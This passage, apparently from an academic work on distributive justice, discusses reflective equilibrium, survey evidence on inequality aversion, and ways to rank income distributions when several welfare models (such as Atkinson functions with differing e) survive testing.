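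In another case, a country recovering from a dictatorship could accept a large loan for reconstruction, but only if it denied workers the right to strike and to choose their occupation freely. Again, further versions added groups who would gain from the loan. The table gives the percentage of students who sided with the worst off in every version.

| Year | Students | Always helped the disabled person | Always protected the workers' rights |
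|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 65 | 72% | 74% |
| 1990 | 93 | 58% | 55% |
| 1993 | 81 | 49% | 59% |
| 2002 | 80 | 40% | 53% |
| 2003 | 99 | 32% | 36% |

Maximin requires helping the worst off, no matter how many other people would gain from the alternative. Someone with moderate inequality aversion would choose to educate the children if there were enough of them. In 1989, 28 per cent of the students would have educated four children rather than help the disabled person, but in 2003 two thirds would have. A researcher who went by the majority could have reported that maximin passed this test in 1989 and failed it in 2003.

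Because the make-up of the samples varied, Gaertner controlled for the students' age, sex, subject, work experience, family background and expected income. The decline remained statistically significant in both cases. Each survey involved different students at the same university, so the figures show a change between generations of students there, and individual students may not have changed their minds.

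To recognise drift, a researcher has to ask comparable samples the same question on several dates and look for a consistent direction of change. Hufe and Weishaar found that individual answers can vary within a week, so two surveys are not enough.

Despite the drift, the students of 2003 may have given the worst off as much priority as the students of 1989 did, if they thought that educating children would benefit everybody. Several students commented that education increases a country's future wealth. Gaertner also points to the shortage of money at German universities and the country's poor results in international school tests.

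Gaertner suggests that such a series of surveys might trace a path of short-term reflective equilibria, with one around 1989 and 1990 and, very tentatively, another around 2002 and 2003. This stretches the term, because stable answers show steady opinion without showing that anyone has adjusted principles and judgements to each other.

### One person, several equilibria

The scoring model of Beisbart and colleagues can show how one person might reach different equilibria from the same judgements. Consider again the theorist who accepts the transfer principle but thinks the Alfaland transfer makes things worse. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, keeping the axiom scored 0.98 and restricting it scored 0.78. Suppose she now decides that her initial judgements deserve more respect than a tidy theory, and exchanges the last two weights:

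Keep the axiom: 0.35 · 1 + 0.10 · 1 + 0.55 · 0.8 = 0.89

Restrict the axiom: 0.35 · 1 + 0.10 · 0.6 + 0.55 · 1 = 0.96

She now keeps her judgement about Alfaland, although she has learned nothing new about it. Restricting the axiom lowers systematicity by twice as much as keeping it lowers faithfulness, so she will restrict it whenever faithfulness has more than twice the weight of systematicity. Even with moderate weights of 0.50 for account, 0.15 for systematicity and 0.35 for faithfulness, restricting the axiom scores 0.94 and keeping it scores 0.93.

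Her choice also depends on the formula. If she squares the shortfalls, as Beisbart and colleagues do, she will restrict the axiom only when faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. With weights of 0.50 and 0.15, she would restrict the axiom under the simple formula but keep it under the squared one.

A theorist can check for this kind of indeterminacy by starting from the same judgements and repeating the adjustment with other reasonable weights, or with the rival principles considered in a different order. If the result changes, another survey will probably not help much, because she is uncertain about how to weigh the judgements she already has.

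### Conflicting values within one person

Weights may be hard to choose because a person's values conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this internal pluralism. They study how people want automated decision rules to work, but their argument is relevant to any survey that makes people choose between two options. In their example, someone wants a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare her family, but she has to choose between 1,000 people and her mother. She has strong reasons on both sides and may have no answer she regards as authoritative. If the survey forces her to choose, she may answer arbitrarily, and the researcher will record a preference she doesn't have.

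Flanigan and Si also show that surveys can fail to detect some values. A person may want a rule not to harm one group disproportionately. What she wants in one case then depends on what the rule does in all the others, but surveys usually ask about each case separately. They show that such answers cannot reveal whether a person holds the values that depend most strongly on other cases.

An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, which Schokkaert and Tarroux review, shows how one person can apply two standards of fairness. Two equally poor Kenyan households shared 20 lottery tickets, one of which would win ten dollars. A computer allocated ten tickets, and a participant allocated the other ten. If the computer had given the first household six, participants could equalise the chances by giving it four more, and they did so in over 60 per cent of such decisions. Some participants then learned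 that the winning ticket was among the ten they had allocated, and could revise their allocation. They tended to switch to giving each household five of those ten.

The switch makes the chances equal given the new information. But a person who always plans to switch gives the first household 11 of the 20 tickets, or a 55 per cent chance, from the start. She can't give the households equal chances both before and after the news. Manski describes a similar tension in American institutions, which require people in the same position to pay the same income tax but use lotteries to decide who faces a tax audit or serves on a jury.

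The form of a question can also change which value a person applies. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe a study that compared a complete clean-up of a polluted beach, for 750,000 dollars a year, with a partial one for 250,000. When people chose directly, 48 per cent picked the complete clean-up. Others instead stated what cost would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. This resembles the conflict between the two estimates of e in Finland. Cailloux and Destercke argue that if someone's preference changes with irrelevant details of presentation, we should not assume she has a definite preference between every pair of options.

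### When the survey contradicts the theorist

Even fairly united public opinion can conflict with the theorist's equilibrium. Suppose she keeps the transfer principle after considering every rival she knows, but most people still reject the Alfaland transfer after researchers have checked that they understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response is that a philosopher who has followed the method correctly has justified her principles to others as well as herself. Another is that she has not justified them to people who begin with different judgements.

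Before calling the result indeterminate, the theorist should check whether she gave the survey any weight when she adjusted her views. If she didn't, she left out relevant evidence and should include it. If she did, and still finds the principle more credible than the public's judgment, she is left with two models, the one she has most reason to believe and the one that fits what the public thinks. They may serve different purposes, since a minister who needs votes cannot rely on the first alone.

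Schokkaert and Tarroux see the unpopularity of prioritarianism as a reason to confront the opposing opinions, for example by asking whether the transfer principle really becomes problematic in a society of more than two people. A theorist who can answer that question is in a better position than one who only reports that the public disagrees with her.

### Whether reflection brings people together

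Much of this disagreement might be temporary if careful reflection tended to bring people to the same equilibrium. Researchers can't watch thousands of people reflect for years, so they have used computer models instead.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the scoring model. He generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences linked by random arguments, and gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments. For another 30 topics, he tried all 2,186 possible starting positions. He looked only at outcomes that had the highest available score and whose theory and commitments matched exactly, because a critic could blame disagreement between less successful outcomes on poor reasoning.

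The thinkers could reach different equilibria even from the same starting point, because two revisions sometimes scored equally well and the computer then chose between them at random. But the process increased agreement overall. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows for several justified positions without implying that "anything goes".

In these simulations, every thinker gave the same weights to account, systematicity and faithfulness. Real theorists may not, and different weights could reverse the verdict on the transfer principle. The increase in agreement is therefore better evidence about people who start from different judgements but share standards than about people whose standards differ.

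Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Their simulated thinkers start with a rule and meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone proposes a new thought experiment. When the rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, a thinker can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or become more tolerant of cases that fit it imperfectly. Two thinkers who start with the same rule and intuitions may choose differently and can therefore reach different equilibria.

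Baumgaertner and Lassiter guaranteed that every thinker would reach an equilibrium, and made other assumptions that favoured success. The communities of thinkers still had great difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria. Sharing intuitions, initial rules or ways of handling conflicts could reduce the divergence, but thinkers who shared a great deal could still reach different equilibria.

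The two studies are compatible, since people can move closer together and still hold many different views. Neither study let the thinkers influence each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly through such influence. If they are right, economists may agree on the transfer principle because they have read the same textbooks and refereed each other's papers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for it.

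### What several equilibria might mean

Some critics conclude that reflective equilibrium leads to relativism, because each model seems to be justified only for the person who reached it. This would be a serious problem for a social welfare function, because a country can't have one income tax for citizens who accept the transfer principle and another for those who don't. But the conclusion follows only if reaching an equilibrium is always enough to justify a person in accepting a model, and Scanlon denies this.

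Rawls accepted that even one person might not have a unique equilibrium, and that both her initial judgements and the course of her reflection could affect the outcome. He set the matter aside by describing the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not assume objective moral truths. On this modest reading, several equilibria are no more troubling than several native languages, but a government still has no reason to follow one equilibrium rather than another.

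When two people disagree, Scanlon suggests tracing the disagreement back to its source. They may have begun with different judgements, revised them differently or considered different principles. At each point where they diverged, they can ask whose decision was better and whether to change their own. If neither finds anything to criticise in the other's decisions, the two views may be equally justified. Scanlon regards this as pluralism rather than relativism, since the claim that two views are equally justified can be as objective as the claim that one is better.

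Somebody may also have made a mistake that nobody has found. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium believe in objective moral truths and think the method can provide evidence of them. They can allow for different equilibria, because a belief may become better justified without being true. But if two models imply opposite verdicts on Alfaland, these defenders will say that at least one of the models is wrong.

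This is a reasonable working assumption while specific checks remain, such as asking whether the respondents were thinking of well-being or income. But a theorist can always blame an undiscovered error when others reject her favourite model. If she cannot say what sort of error it might be or how to find it, pluralism seems the better interpretation.

### Collecting more evidence

If several models survive because the sample was small or the question was poorly designed, the obvious remedy is more evidence. More evidence is much less useful if people understand the question and still disagree. Surveying another 1,000 Norwegians would measure their views more precisely, but would not bring those views closer to the Americans'.

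Researchers can also let people answer that they are undecided. Flanigan and Si simulated a researcher who learns a person's preferences through a series of comparisons. The researcher needed considerably fewer questions to learn them accurately when the person could give this answer. An "undecided" answer is informative because it suggests that the reasons on each side are nearly balanced, or that the person has little reason to care about either option.

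People may also say they are undecided to avoid thinking. Cailloux and Destercke mention that Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal addresses this problem by treating two options as incomparable for someone who will pay a small amount to postpone choosing between them. In the Alfaland question, a researcher could let participants postpone the choice for a few cents, deducted from their fee.

The main drawback of waiting for more evidence is that existing policy stays in place. If the current tax system leaves the poorest person with 10 when she could have 15, postponing the decision has the same effect as choosing the less equal distribution. Opinion may also change before the research is finished, as it did in Osnabrück.

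### Using a separate model for each context

A theorist could use a different e for each country, as well as separate rules for needs and tastes. Freivogel and Cacean similarly argue that researchers should choose between variants of the scoring model based on the context in which they plan to use it.

This respects the evidence that people's answers depend on the setting, but someone has to draw the boundaries between settings. An international climate policy affects both Norwegians and Americans, and there is no obvious reason to use one country's e rather than the other's. Separate national models may also give too much authority to existing institutions. In Alesina and Angeletos's model, low taxes help produce the attitudes that support them, so a government that used those attitudes to justify low taxes would be relying partly on the effects of its own policy.

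A theorist who defines the contexts after seeing the results can also save any model by assigning each answer that contradicts it to a new context.

### Votes and averages

When people vote to settle a political disagreement, the result can depend on whether they vote on axioms or on the theory the axioms imply. Suppose three citizens agree that only well-being matters, but one rejects the transfer principle, another rejects separability and the third rejects continuity. Each axiom has two votes out of three, so a vote on the axioms adopts all of them, and together they imply prioritarianism. But prioritarianism satisfies all three axioms, so each citizen would have to vote against the theory itself.

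Averages have a similar problem. Suppose that half the population has an e of 0.5 and the other half an e of 3. The first group then values an extra unit for someone with an income of 10 twice as much as one for someone with 40, and the second group values it 64 times as much. Averaging e gives 1.75, which implies a ratio of about 11. Averaging the ratios gives 33, which implies an e of about 2.5. The result therefore depends on which quantity is averaged, and nobody in the population holds either average view.

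Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that nobody has established when taking the mean, median or majority answer leads to socially desirable outcomes. They also think it is too early to base tax policy directly on the existing studies.

Manski proposes letting each person's utility include her views about equity as well as her own circumstances, and illustrates this with a utilitarian government that adds up these utilities. The method uses more information than a vote because it can take account of how strongly people feel. But adding utilities itself reflects a controversial view of distribution, and a prioritarian would combine them differently. Manski acknowledges that different ways of aggregating preferences contain different views of equity.

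The method also has to deal with people who want more inequality or favour discrimination. Manski notes that his general framework can include such preferences. Many economists leave out people's feelings about others altogether. Fleurbaey explains that they do so to keep the allocation of resources from depending on how benevolent or malevolent people happen to be. A government could exclude only the malevolent preferences, but it would then need a moral standard from outside the aggregation.

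Some demands cannot be met together, however we count them. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others. Suppose it cures 80 per cent of treated patients in one group and 40 per cent in another. If we treat the same share of each group, a larger share of the first group will be cured. To cure equal shares of both groups, we must treat twice as large a share of the second. A policy halfway between the two satisfies neither those who want equal treatment nor those who want equal results.

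### Giving weights to models

A theorist who is unsure which model is right can instead weight each by her confidence in it, then choose the option with the highest weighted score. This works only if the models' scores are comparable, and the Atkinson function's scores are not.

With e = 0.5, the distribution X = (10, 20, 60), in thousands of euros, scores 1.42 higher than Y = (15, 20, 40). With e = 3, Y scores 0.0026 higher than X. If both models have equal weight, X wins easily. But if the theorist enters the same incomes in millions, the first difference becomes 0.045 and the second about 2,604, so Y wins, even though the choice of unit should make no difference to what is just.

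She can avoid this by converting each score into an equivalent equal income, which is the income that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. For e = 0.5, this is 26.3 for X and 23.9 for Y. For e = 3, it is 15.3 for X and 19.9 for Y. The averages are 20.8 and 21.9, so Y ranks higher whatever the currency unit. X would rank higher only if she gave e = 0.5 a weight of more than about two thirds.

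This procedure always produces a ranking and accounts for how much is at stake under each model, but the theorist has to justify both the weights and the common scale. If she takes the weights from the share of respondents who support each model, she is averaging public opinion. If she chooses them herself, the result may hide the disagreement and look more precise than her evidence.

### Asserting only what the models share

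The most cautious response is to rank one option above another only when every admissible model does so. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that do this for one person's preferences. The researcher starts with all the models that might represent the person, discards those that conflict with what the person has said, and calls a preference "necessary" if it holds in all the remaining models. Pairs of options that these models rank differently stay unranked.

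Suppose every Atkinson function with an e between 0.5 and 3 has survived testing, and a government can choose X, Y or a third distribution, Z = (14, 19, 38). The table gives each distribution's equivalent equal income for several values of e.

| e | X = (10, 20, 60) | Y = (15, 20, 40) | Z = (14, 19, 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
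| 3 | 15.3 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

Y is better than Z at every admissible value of e, because every income in Y is higher. X and Y tie at e = 1, because their middle incomes are the same and 10 × 60 equals 15 × 40. X is better when e is below 1 and Y is better when it is above 1, so their order is undetermined. The order of X and Z is also undetermined, because it changes at an e of about 1.3. The government can still rule out Z, because Y is available and better according to every admissible model.

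Such a ranking is also possible in some cases where not everyone gains. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite a theorem about all functions that add up a value for each income, where extra income never lowers the value and never adds more at a higher income than at a lower one. All of them rank one distribution at least as high as another if the total income of the poorest person, of the poorest two, and so on up to the whole group, is never lower in the first. These totals are 15, 35 and 75 for Y, and 13, 35 and 74 for (13, 22, 39). Y is therefore better for every e above zero, although its middle person has less, so the two can be ranked without estimating e.

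A narrower range of e settles more cases. For example, (9.9, 30, 60) beats X for every e between 0.5 and 3, but at a very high e the poorest person's loss of 0.1 would count for more than the middle person's gain of 10. Admitting other kinds of model settles fewer cases. Someone who cared only about the gap between the richest and poorest would prefer Z to Y, since the gap is 24 in Z and 25 in Y. If the theorist admitted that view, she could no longer rank Y and Z. Her conclusions therefore depend on how good her reasons are for excluding other models.

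The greatest drawback is that the ranking leaves options unranked where the models disagree, which is where a government most needs help. It can also allow a series of decisions that leaves people worse off. A government that starts with Y may move to X because the models disagree about which is better, and later move from X to Z for the same reason. It has then exchanged Y for Z, even though every admissible model ranks Z lower. To avoid this, the government has to keep track of the options it has given up and refuse any new option that every admissible model ranks below one of them.

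A government may also need a way to choose between X and Y. Manski recommends that a planner who does not know which of two treatments works better minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best choice. This rule favours Y when applied to the equivalent equal incomes, because the largest possible regret is 4.6 for X and 2.4 for Y. The government doesn't have to say how likely each value of e is to be right, but its choice depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the admissible values ran from 0 to 1.5, the largest regret would be 1.9 for X and 5 for Y, and the rule would favour X.
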